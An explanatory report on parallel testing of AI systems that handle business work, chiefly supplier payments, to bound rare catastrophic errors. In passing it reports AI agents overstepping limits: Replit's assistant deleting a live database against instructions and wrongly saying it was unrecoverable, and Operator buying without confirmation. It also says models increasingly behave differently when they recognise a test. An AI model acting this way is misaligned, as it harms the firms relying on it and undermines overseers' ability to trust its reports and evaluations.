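# Bounding the risk of rare catastrophic errors in AI-generated business work by parallel testing

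## Rare disasters in business use of AI, and what parallel testing means

Firms now let AI systems write reports, answer customers, pay invoices and change records, often with nobody checking each result before it takes effect. Most mistakes are cheap to fix, but a few are very expensive. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools as well as producing text. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "heavy-tailed severity" for this pattern, in which most failures do little harm and some are catastrophic.

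Parallel testing is one way to look for expensive failures before they cause losses. A firm gives the AI system the same cases that its existing process handles, and someone checks what the AI would have done. How much the firm learns depends on how rare the failures are and how many cases it checks.

Suppose a firm makes 200,000 payments to suppliers each year and would like an AI system to make them. The firm calls an output catastrophic if using it would lose $1 million or more, as would happen if the system paid an invoice for 1.5 million yen as 1.5 million dollars. The firm will tolerate one catastrophic output in ten years, or one in 2,000,000 payments. This is its limit on the failure rate, which is the probability that an output is catastrophic when the case comes from the mix of invoices, users, tools and data in real use. Ordinary mistakes, such as a payment made two days late,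 do not count towards this rate.

### Average quality and tail risk

Most published scores for AI systems are averages, such as the share of tasks a system completes correctly. Tail risk is the part of a firm's total risk that comes from rare, very large losses. Two systems can match on average quality and be far apart on tail risk, as in this made-up comparison for the payments firm:

| | System A | System B |
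|---|---|---|
| Payments handled correctly | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong payments in a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Failure rate (catastrophic outputs only) | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Catastrophic outputs to expect | 1 in ten years | 100 a year |
| Chance that a test of 300 payments contains none | over 99.9% | 86% |

A manager who watched only the error rate would see no difference between the two systems, although System B would cost the firm at least $100 million a year. A test of 300 payments would probably not reveal the difference either, because each system would make about three mistakes and System B would have an 86% chance of making no catastrophic ones.

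Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, are often about this size or smaller. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks involving refunds and bookings. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because violations are a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would hide. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations, with minor violations weighted 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and severe ones 1. This score still loses information. An agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks and one with severe violations on 1% would both score 0.99, but a firm worried about million-dollar losses would much prefer the first.

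Some evidence suggests that short tests hide differences between real models. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 90 prompts on safety and security topics, first three times each, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then up to 100 times each. In the longer test, Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful output 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a fourfold gap. The gap grew to elevenfold when Broadwater also counted failures to refuse, and shrank to two and a half when gibberish counted too, so the comparison depends heavily on the definition of failure. However, the models' scores on the short test ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99, so their averages already differed. The failures were also common, and 9,000 outputs per model are too few to measure a gap between failure rates of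 one in 2,000,000 and one in 200,000.

AI can reduce average errors while making the worst losses larger. Hatmi (2026) argues in *The Flattening* that when AI standardises the information behind a company's decisions without proper management, average decision errors fall by 38% while worst-case quarterly losses rise by 56%. Those percentages are not a reliable guide for other firms, but the direction is plausible because people who rely on the same system tend to be wrong at the same time, whereas independent mistakes partly cancel out.

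### What a clean record can prove

A trial is one case that the AI system handles and somebody checks for catastrophic failure. The trial is clean if the checker finds none. No number of clean trials can show that the failure rate is zero, because a system with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of producing no catastrophic output in n independent trials, which is above zero for any p below 1.

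Suppose the payments firm tests for a full year and all 200,000 trials are clean. A system that exactly met the firm's tolerance would have a 90% chance of producing this result, and one that failed ten times as often would still have a 37% chance, so a clean year is weak evidence of which system the firm has.

The firm can, however, rule out failure rates so high that a clean record would have been unlikely. The upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence, usually 95%. For a clean record, that is the rate at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty, and the rule of three puts it at about 3/n. After its clean year, the firm has an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000, which is 30 times the rate it tolerates. The system may be much better than that, but the firm has no evidence of it yet. "Demonstrating the absence" of catastrophic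 failures can only mean showing that their rate is below a stated bound at a stated confidence, and a buyer needs both numbers to judge a vendor's claim.

Computer scientists ran into this problem long before language models existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated that testing a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers on every pair of inputs would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...", and proposed examining a program's internal structure to prove it correct. A firm that rents a large language model can hardly do that. But the payments firm only wants to know the error rate over the cases it actually meets, and a sample of those cases is evidence about that rate.

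### Two meanings of "parallel testing"

In a parallel run, the AI system and the existing process handle the same cases for a period, and the firm compares the results. The payments firm, for example, can check the AI's payments against the clerks'. But testing this way is slow, because the firm gets only 200,000 cases a year.

"Parallel" can also mean running many copies of the AI at once to collect trials faster. If each payment took one minute, a thousand copies could work through ten years of archived invoices, two million in all, in about 33 hours. Somebody would then have to judge every output, and old invoices may not resemble next year's. Broadwater collected trials in a similar way, by running the same prompts repeatedly, and warned that treating the repeats as independent may make the results look more certain than they are. A firm can combine the two methods, for instance by having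 several copies of the AI handle every live invoice alongside the clerks.

The parallel run comes from the early decades of business computing, when firms moved clerical work onto machines and feared a botched changeover. J. Lyons & Co., a London catering company, built LEO I, probably the world's first business computer. According to Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024), a payroll trial succeeded on 1 January 1953, but LEO I did not seem reliable enough for the regular payroll, which had a weekly deadline, until December. In the Society of Actuaries' *Electronic Data Processing*, Jasper Moore of the insurer Crown Life describes a true parallel run, in which the company ran a new computer in parallel on a ten percent sample for six months before moving its ordinary policy work to it on 1 January 1962. Time magazine reported that Pennsylvania officials started the state's payroll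 computer too quickly, and that it issued wildly wrong checks and left employees without pay just before Christmas, after which clerks took the job back.

Running the old and new systems in parallel became standard advice, despite the expense of doing the work twice. EDUCAUSE's *Implementing the System* calls conversion without a parallel period "almost unthinkable" and suggests a minimum of three months. It adds that the quality of the checking may matter more than the length of the period.

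Three months was long enough to find the faults those firms were looking for. A conventional payroll program with a wrong tax table makes the same mistake every payday, so a few pay cycles will expose it. AI agents are less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that models able to solve a task often failed to solve it consistently over repeated attempts. Their worst failures may also be extremely rare. The payments firm handles 50,000 payments in three months, and a system with ten times the tolerable failure rate would have a 78% chance of processing them all without a catastrophic output.

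### Whether unproven reliability holds back adoption

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence people need before giving consequential work to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety concerns already slow the spread of AI in high-stakes tasks and will continue to. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also cite a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer during testing.

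AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the agent-reliability research, puts the accuracy needed for autonomous high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.999%, the payments firm would make two wrong payments a year. It would hardly notice two trivial errors, but two catastrophic ones would be 20 times its tolerance.

Other evidence for slow adoption is mostly about ordinary quality. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from June 2026, cites a benchmark of tax work on which the best model succeeded on about 78% of single attempts but got five attempts out of five right only about 29% of the time, though newer models have appeared since. Fortune reported in April 2026 on an MIT study in which people experienced in the jobs graded AI output on more than 11,000 tasks. About 65% of the results were at least "minimally sufficient" in late 2025, and the researchers thought widespread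 automation "may still be some distance away", particularly where tolerance for errors is low. That is a reasonable inference, but the study did not measure rare disasters. A roundtable that Fortune (2025) held with industry insiders provides more direct, though anecdotal, evidence. Participants described a paradox in which moving fast requires trust but trust takes a long time to build, which slows the use of agents.

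The opposing view is that people learn about many harms only by using the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, models a society whose regulators learn this way and finds that faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner. The case is stronger if adoption is reversible. In an earlier Project Syndicate article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans called for small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about risks over time, but they find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

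These models concern whole societies. For a single firm, the case for learning in use depends on whether it can limit the loss from each mistake. A simple exposure cap is one way to do this. If the payment software blocks the AI from paying any invoice above $10,000, no single payment can lose $1 million, and the firm needs much less proof beforehand. It would still have to watch for many small errors adding up.

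In live operation, a firm will quickly discover a mistake that happens every week, but it will discover a one-in-2,000,000 failure no faster than in a parallel run of the same size, and it will bear the loss when the failure occurs. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models firms choosing between pilots and full deployment, likewise rejects the idea that early deployment always produces useful learning. The payments firm could reasonably start with small invoices straight away, but it would learn little from a clean record on those about how the system handles a payment of several million dollars.

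## Defining a catastrophic output and the rate a firm can tolerate

Two people checking the same payment could disagree about whether the payments firm's $1 million limit applies. Suppose the AI sends $1.5 million to a supplier that the firm owes $10,000. One checker might count a loss of $1.49 million, while another might expect the supplier to return the excess and count almost no loss. The firm should write down rules for such cases before the test starts, because once it has seen the results it will be tempted to decide them in the AI's favour.

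### Writing a definition that two graders would apply alike

The firm first has to decide which losses count toward the $1 million. If it counts only money paid out, a grader can read the figure off the payment. Legal fees, staff time and lost business are real costs too, but graders would have to guess them, and their guesses would differ. Firms that handle sensitive data can partly avoid this problem by defining specific events, such as exposing the bank details of 1,000 suppliers, as catastrophic whatever they cost.

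A firm often needs someone else's cooperation to undo a mistake. In August 2020 Citigroup's staff meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent almost $900 million. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citigroup waited two years for an appeals court to rule in its favour. One workable rule is to count money as lost unless the firm can take it back without anyone else's consent. This will overstate some losses, but graders won't have to predict whether a recipient will return the money.

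The definition should also cover harm to people outside the firm. If the AI's mistake costs suppliers or customers $1 million, the firm's accounts may not show a loss until someone sues.

Some outputs, such as payments, take effect at once, but others, such as reports, do harm only if someone acts on them. The simplest rule is for graders to assume that the next person follows the output without noticing the mistake. If graders instead discount mistakes that a manager would probably catch, they are testing the AI and the manager together, and the result no longer applies once the firm removes the manager.

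Writing down what does not count also helps. Rabanser and colleagues did this in the instructions for the AI model that judged their customer-service tests. An agent that cancels a booking commits a violation only if the customer neither requested nor confirmed it. Refusing to cancel is not a violation, and neither is showing customers their own data.

With these choices made, the payments firm's definition might read:

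An output is catastrophic if, left uncorrected, it would cause the firm to pay a recipient at least $1 million more than it owes them, or cost suppliers or customers at least that much. Money the firm can take back without anyone else's consent does not count, nor do late payments or refusals to pay.

Real incidents are useful for testing a draft definition. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database and, according to Jason Lemkin, the software investor using it, wrongly claimed that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin then restored it. The deletion would not count as catastrophic under the reversibility rule, but a grader who believed the assistant would have counted it. Graders therefore need to check for themselves whether a backup works. A firm might also count every unauthorised deletion of live data, since the next one could affect a system with no backup.

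OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 without confirmation, according to Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post columnist who was testing it. The agent broke an important rule, but the loss was trivial, so a definition of catastrophe based on money would exclude the error. Such errors are still worth logging as warnings, because the same failure on a $3 million order would be a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The harm depended on business owners following the advice and could fall on their workers or customers, so a definition limited to immediate losses for the organization running the AI would miss it.

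### Choosing what to count

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents in general, because people disagree about what a failure is and an agent may meet any web page or instruction. The payments firm has an easier problem, with a single task, a dollar limit and years of past invoices. It still has to choose a unit. Suppose the AI takes ten steps to make each payment, handles invoices in batches of 100, and works 250 days a year:

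| Unit | Number in a year | Rate that gives one catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 2,000,000 | 1 in 20,000,000 |
| Payment | 200,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Batch (one agent episode) | 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Working day | 250 | 1 in 2,500 |

A vendor's promised failure rate of 1 in 20,000 meets the firm's tolerance if failures are counted per batch, but is a hundred times too high if they are counted per payment.

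These conversions assume that catastrophic outputs occur one at a time. In practice, an agent that misreads a currency may repeat the mistake throughout a batch, which is a different problem from the same number of bad payments spread across many batches. Losses can also add up without any single payment reaching the limit. For example, a hundred overpayments of $15,000 lose $1.5 million. The payments firm counts by payment to make it easy to compare the AI with the clerks, but its graders should also add up the losses in each batch.

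Counting only final outputs can miss damage an agent does along the way. An agent might pay the right supplier the right amount after emailing the whole supplier list to a stranger. When an AI system can take actions, graders need to review the full episode.

### How researchers have measured severity

Many studies count AI mistakes, but few assess how bad they are. One that does is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, September 2025), which compared AI models with professionals. Experts in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote tasks that reflected their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other experts ranked unlabelled work from a person and from an AI model. The tasks took a professional almost seven hours on average.

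The team then took the deliverables on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked more experts to rate how bad they were. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which the researchers defined as harmful or dangerously wrong if used in real life. Their examples were insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud and suggesting actions that would cause physical harm. About 26% were "bad", meaning unusable but not dangerous, and about half were "acceptable but subpar". In the other 23%, the new graders thought GPT-5 had done better than the human.

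The 3% figure covers only the losing deliverables. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons outright, so it lost at most 61%. If none of the deliverables that won or tied was catastrophic, at most about 1.8% of all deliverables (one in 55) were. That assumption may be too generous, since a grader could prefer a polished report without spotting a dangerous error.

A rate of 1.8% is about 37,000 times the payments firm's limit, but the two definitions are too different to compare the rates directly. Insulting a customer would rarely cost $1 million. But graders might call a spreadsheet with a wrong total merely "bad", even though a firm that paid the total could lose millions. The experts also didn't rate the human deliverables for severity, so their ratings don't show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than the professionals. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

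The study's cost figures help explain why firms want to stop checking every output. An expert took an average of 109 minutes to review a deliverable, at a cost of $86, compared with $361 to do the task from scratch. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a person if nobody checked its work, but only 1.18 times cheaper if an expert reviewed every result and redid the inadequate ones. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which could easily reverse the conclusion. If 1.8% of outputs were catastrophic, an $86 review that caught all of them would pay for itself if each one would otherwise cost the firm more than about $5,000.

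A firm can also look separately at the two parts of the safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. Harm severity is based on the worst violation in each run that has one.

In their customer-service test, agents work for an airline and must not make unauthorised changes, get refunds or charges wrong, skip identity checks or let customers talk them out of company policy. The table below uses results from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for the Google models, *Provider*. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one.

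| Model | Released | Runs with a violation | Average severity of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 64% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3% | 0.25 |

The newer models break rules far less often than Claude 3 Haiku, but they still make severe mistakes. GPT-5.5 came second of 15 agents on overall reliability. Its average severity was 0.60, so at least one violation was in the top band, because the other bands count for 0.5 at most. Its scores are consistent with five violations in 78 runs, one or two of them severe, although five runs of each of the 26 tasks should make 130. The newest models differ by only about three runs, which is too few to rank them. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that wrong charges and refunds were the most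 common violation, which matters more than the ranking to a firm that moves money.

The severity labels are easy to misread. The AI judge scored each error from 0 to 10 and was told that scores of 6 to 8 were "high", with exposure of personal data as an example. The researchers later regrouped the scores, so a 7 counts as medium in their final metric. The bands don't correspond to sums of money, and an airline refund would hardly ever reach $1 million, so these results are little help in estimating how often an agent would make a payment that large by mistake.

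Few data exist on the severity of later models' errors. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that, across 711 business workflows, GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 in every matched configuration. Where GPT-5.5 had reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of the failures were unnecessary actions or wrong values written into records. These could include duplicate payments or misplaced decimal points, but the counts do not separate those from harmless duplicates.

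Another approach is to imagine failures in advance. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks and label each from minimal to critical. Workers who read a sample from their own jobs rated the scenarios' plausibility at 4.03 out of 5. Mistaken actions by AI agents made up 31% of the scenarios and included the most severe ones. About a fifth involved workers gradually losing their skills or their ability to oversee the AI, which a test of outputs would not detect. Because the scenarios are imagined, these shares are not failure rates, but the list could help a firm notice harms that its definition leaves out.

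### From a tolerated frequency to a tolerable rate

To get a tolerable failure rate, a firm divides the number of catastrophic outputs it would accept in a year by the number of cases it handles in a year. The payments firm accepts one in ten years, or 0.1 a year:

tolerable failure rate = 0.1 ÷ 200,000 = 1 in 2,000,000

The limit is a long-run average. If failures are independent, a system that exactly met it would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophic output over ten years and a 26% chance of two or more. Managers who would shut down such a system after a single catastrophic output would probably face that decision within the decade.

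The rate also depends on volume. If the firm grows to 400,000 payments a year, the AI must fail half as often per payment to stay within the same tolerance. If the firm also lets AI approve contracts, that tolerance has to cover failures in both payments and contracts.

An exposure cap also changes the tolerable error rate. Suppose only 1,000 invoices a year are for $1 million or more, and the payment software stops the AI from paying that much on any other invoice. All the catastrophic risk from single payments then lies in those 1,000 invoices, so the firm can concentrate its testing on them. If it still accepts one catastrophe in ten years, or 0.1 a year, the tolerable rate among them is 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

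Managers have to choose the tolerated failure rate themselves, and they can start from the cost of checking. At the payments firm's limit of 1 in 2,000,000, with a $1 million loss per failure, the expected loss is 50 cents per payment. If a clerk's check cost $2 per payment, the firm would spend $400,000 a year to avoid an average loss of $100,000. The check would break even at a failure rate of 1 in 500,000, so by this reasoning the firm's limit is four times stricter than it needs to be. The stricter limit makes sense if some losses would be far above $1 million, or if the firm could not survive two losses close together.

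### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

Aviation regulators grade failures from minor to catastrophic and require the worst to be the rarest. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Businesses can use the same kind of grading. The payments firm might accept one loss a month above $10,000, one a year above $100,000 and one every ten years above $1 million. Those limits are about 1 in 17,000, 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2,000,000 payments. The firm can test the first limit within months, long before it has much evidence on the third.

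The aviation target is stricter than most business work needs. One catastrophic payment in ten years is one in about 88,000 hours, more than 11,000 times the rate the aviation target allows. A looser limit is reasonable when the worst outcome is a $1 million loss rather than a plane crash. A firm whose AI gives medical advice or controls machinery would need a limit closer to the aviation target.

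Figures from industrial safety can mislead in the other direction. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. For rarely used systems, its strictest level, SIL 4, allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Rabanser and colleagues quote only the stricter end of that range. The payments firm's limit of 1 in 2,000,000 is at least 20 times stricter per case, but the firm handles 200,000 cases a year, whereas a plant might need its shutdown system only once a year. At SIL 4, that shutdown system would fail less than once in 10,000 years, while an AI system with the same reliability per payment could make between 2 and 20 catastrophic payments every year.

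### Whether AI should only have to match people

People make mistakes far more often than any of these targets allow. HEART, a method J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s to estimate human error, starts from about 1 error in 50 for quick, routine work and about 1 in 2,500 for highly practised work in very good conditions.

Those rates cover errors of every size. Disasters are much rarer because most errors are small and colleagues catch many of the others. Suppose the payments firm's clerks make an error in 1 in 2,500 payments, 1 in 100 of those errors would lose $1 million, and a second clerk misses 1 in 10 of those. The firm would then lose $1 million on 1 in 2,500,000 payments, just within its tolerance. The 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 figures are made up, but the calculation shows that the AI has to be compared with the clerks and their checks combined, which is a much harder standard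 to beat than one clerk working alone.

Human checks fail as well. Three people approved Citigroup's payment to the Revlon lenders. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that in the previous year the bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more, in which it processed the wrong amount but recovered the money.

There is a good argument that AI should only have to do as well as the people it replaces. If a firm's clerks lose $1 million every five years and the AI would lose that much every ten, the firm loses money by keeping the clerks. A standard that the existing process has never met can leave everyone worse off when it is applied only to AI.

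Firms rarely know how often their own staff cause disasters. If the payments firm finds one catastrophic payment in ten years of records, its clerks' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 360,000 to 1 in 79 million. Even if an AI system matches the clerks' rate per payment, the risk may differ, because copies of one system can all make the same mistake on the same day, and cheap AI work encourages firms to handle more cases. The firm's checks may also catch human errors better than AI errors. For example, a supervisor who is good at spotting typing mistakes may not think to check whether an invoice exists.

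For these reasons a fixed limit is the safer main standard, and the human record is more useful for judging whether that limit is realistic. The firm can improve that record by having the same graders check the clerks' payments under the same definition. The AI and the clerks will probably both go a year without making a catastrophic payment, but losses above $10,000 should be common enough to compare.

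## Setting up a parallel run

Once the payments firm has its definition and its limit, it has to decide how closely the test should resemble real work. It has four main options, listed here from least to most realistic:

| Design | What the firm can observe | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past invoices | The AI's payments on cases whose outcome is known | Faults in live data and new kinds of invoice | Checking the outputs |
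| Shadow run on live invoices | The AI's payments on today's data, with its gaps and delays | How suppliers and colleagues would have responded | Checking, a copy of the payment systems and the clerks' full workload |
| Double processing with blind grading | How often the AI and the clerks each go wrong | How suppliers and colleagues would have responded | The costs of a shadow run, plus grading the clerks |
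| Live use with every payment reviewed | Real replies and consequences | What would happen without the reviewer | A review of each payment, and any losses the reviewer fails to stop |

A firm can use several of these in turn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to AI that learns by trial and error, recommends replay first, then shadow mode, then a limited live release. That order makes sense for payments too, because a fault found in replay costs almost nothing to fix.

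### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the AI handles archived invoices and the firm compares the AI's payments with the ones the clerks made. This is fast, and the firm already knows which old payments turned out to be wrong. The main danger is giving the AI information that nobody had at the time. If a clerk corrected a supplier's bank details a week after the invoice arrived, the archive will show the corrected details, and the AI will avoid a mistake it would have made on the day. The firm should therefore rebuild each record as it stood when the invoice came in.

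Even a careful replay can miss faults in live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. On past cases its AUROC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one. The team then ran the model on new patients without showing clinicians the results, and its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. This happened mainly because the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the files brought the AUROC back up to about 0.85. An AI that pays invoices could fail just as badly if the archive holds typed text and live invoices arrive as photographs.

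### Shadow runs on live cases

In a shadow run, the AI processes each invoice as it arrives, but only the clerk's payment goes out. The clerks should not see the AI's answer, because they might copy it and hide cases where their own answer would have differed.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) sets out a 90-day plan for smaller companies adopting AI agents and treats shadow mode as the most important part of the plan. Shadow mode can reveal missing data, unreliable connections between systems and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. The plan lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, so by that standard the payments firm is attempting something unusually risky.

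Shadow runs are slow, like any parallel run, and fairly expensive, because the firm still pays its clerks to do all the work.

### Grading people and AI blind

Comparing the AI's payments with the clerks' shows where they differ, but not who is right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI and the hospital staff disagreed, the staff were wrong nearly half the time. In double processing, graders therefore judge both outputs under the same definition, without knowing which came from the AI.

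Graders don't have to review every case. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) compared a small AI model with the larger system used to train it to select home-care workers. The two disagreed on 77 of 880 cases. A professional scheduler judged all 77 blind, along with 115 of the cases on which they agreed, and the researchers weighted the results to match the full set. The small model's rate of wrong approvals had looked steady when the researchers used the larger system's decisions as the answer key. But the small model approved 27% of the workers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 20% for the larger system.

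Suppose the payments firm's AI and clerks differ on 2% of payments, or 4,000 a year, and each check costs $2. When their versions match, one check covers both, so grading everything would cost $408,000, just $8,000 more than grading the AI alone. Grading both versions of the 4,000 disputed payments and a random 10,000 of the others would cost $36,000, but nobody would check the remaining payments, which could include a mistake that both the AI and the clerk made.

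Payments are easy to blind because the firm can reduce each one to a recipient, account, amount, currency and date. Reports and letters are harder because graders may recognise an AI's style. The firm can ask graders to guess the source of each document, and if they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

### Live use with every output reviewed

The most realistic design is to let the AI prepare real payments and have a clerk approve each one. It can cost less than a shadow run because the clerks no longer prepare payments. It is also close to what many firms already do. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents relied on people to check their agents' outputs.

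This design makes it harder to tell how good the AI is on its own. If clerks change very little, the AI may be accurate, or the clerks may not be looking closely, as Poursoltan and colleagues warn. The firm should save each payment as the AI first proposed it and send a random sample to graders who don't know what the clerk decided.

The firm can also lose money when clerks review the AI's payments. Suppose one in 50,000 of the payments the AI proposes is catastrophic, and clerks miss one in ten of those. The AI would then propose four catastrophic payments a year, and the firm would lose $1 million about every two and a half years, which is four times its tolerance.

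### Drawing cases from real work

The results will describe real use only if the test cases come from the same mix of work the AI will handle in practice. The simplest way to ensure this is to include every live invoice. If that is too many, the firm should pick invoices at random, because staff who choose them by hand will tend to leave out the messy ones.

A short run can miss whole categories of work. A kind of invoice that arrives about four times a year, at random, has a 37% chance of not appearing in a three-month run. A run from January to March is certain to miss seasonal work such as the December rush. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run of an AI model that predicted how long heart patients would stay at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital. The run lasted from January to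 June 2024, so it included no autumn admissions. If the payments firm can't wait a full year, it can replay old invoices from the missing months.

Incomplete cases belong in the test too. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of AI agents doing invented public-service tasks, warns that good behaviour with a well-filled set of records is not evidence that an agent will behave well with a sparse one. For the payments firm, this means the test keeps invoices with missing pages and suppliers with no payment history.

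A firm can deliberately check more of its riskiest cases, provided it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose graders check all 1,000 invoices for $1 million or more and a random 1 in 20 of the other 199,000. They look at 10,950 payments and find two catastrophic ones, both on large invoices. Dividing 2 by 10,950 gives a failure rate of 1 in 5,475, which is much too high because the sample contains too many large invoices. The firm should weight each group by its share of the year's payments:

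failure rate = (1,000 ÷ 200,000) × (2 ÷ 1,000) + (199,000 ÷ 200,000) × (0 ÷ 9,950) = 1 in 100,000

Even a small invoice can lead to a disaster, for example if the AI pays a $10,000 invoice in the wrong currency. A simple program can catch such errors by sending graders every payment of $1 million or more that the AI proposes, whatever the size of the invoice.

### Fixing the rules before the start

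The firm should freeze the system before the first trial, including the model version, instructions, software tools, permissions and reference data. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation when any of these change. Suppliers sometimes update the models they host, so the firm should ask for a fixed version and log the version with every trial.

Test results are hard to interpret when the system changes during the test. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese delivery company SF Express used to help auditors decide who was liable for damaged parcels. The team refined the system's rules daily for 22 days and measured different versions on different sets of cases. Accuracy seemed to fall from 81.1% to 77.3%, but the drop disappeared when the team tested every version on the same cases.

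For each trial, the firm should save the AI's inputs, every action it attempted, the replies from other software and the final output, so that graders can review the full episode. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, also recommends recording how often people override the agent and whether it performs consistently across shifts and teams.

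The firm needs to write down its stopping rule, like its definition of failure, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise it can keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose one in 50,000 of the AI's payments is catastrophic, 40 times the firm's limit. Each quarter has a 37% chance of being clean, with no catastrophic payments. If the firm starts again after every bad quarter, it has an 84% chance of getting at least one clean quarter within a year and could present that quarter as proof of safety.

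A better rule is to set the number of trials in advance and count every catastrophic output. If the firm fixes the cause of an error, it starts a separate test of the new version and reports both results. Kwong and colleagues did something similar when they tested their repaired and retrained model on a new group of patients, where its AUROC was about 0.91.

The rules should also cover days when something breaks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a shadow test of a monitor that looks for plausible but made-up output from an AI agent. On its first day, the monitor raised a false alarm about star ratings that were supposed to repeat. The team fixed this before the official test period began, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. A day when the host computer shut down was handled under rules written before anyone read the data. The clean run is good evidence that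 the monitor rarely raises false alarms, but it provides little evidence about whether it would catch real fabrications.

### Copying the systems an agent would change

An AI that only drafts reports can run in shadow mode almost anywhere, but an agent that pays invoices changes records as it works, so it needs a copy of the supplier list, the accounts and the payment software. The cheapest substitute is a program that records each attempted payment and returns a success message. But if the agent then looks up the payment and finds nothing, it may pay again, and the firm will record an error caused by the test setup.

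The firm has to decide how often to reset the working copy to match the live records. Suppose the agent pays an invoice on Monday but records the payment under the wrong supplier, and a reminder arrives on Thursday. If the firm resets the copy every night, the agent will see the clerk's correct record and ignore the reminder, although in real use it might have paid twice. If the firm never resets the copy, the agent has to work with its own mistakes, but its records increasingly differ from the real ones. A reasonable compromise is to reset most copies nightly and let a few run for a month without a reset.

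The copy should look like the original. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. An agent that is more careful when it recognises a test will make the results look too good, so the firm should avoid giveaways such as a supplier called "Test Company". Realistic data also creates a privacy problem. *Read and Ignore* uses invented scenarios because one built from live records would be as sensitive as the records themselves. The payments firm should therefore protect its copy as carefully as the original.

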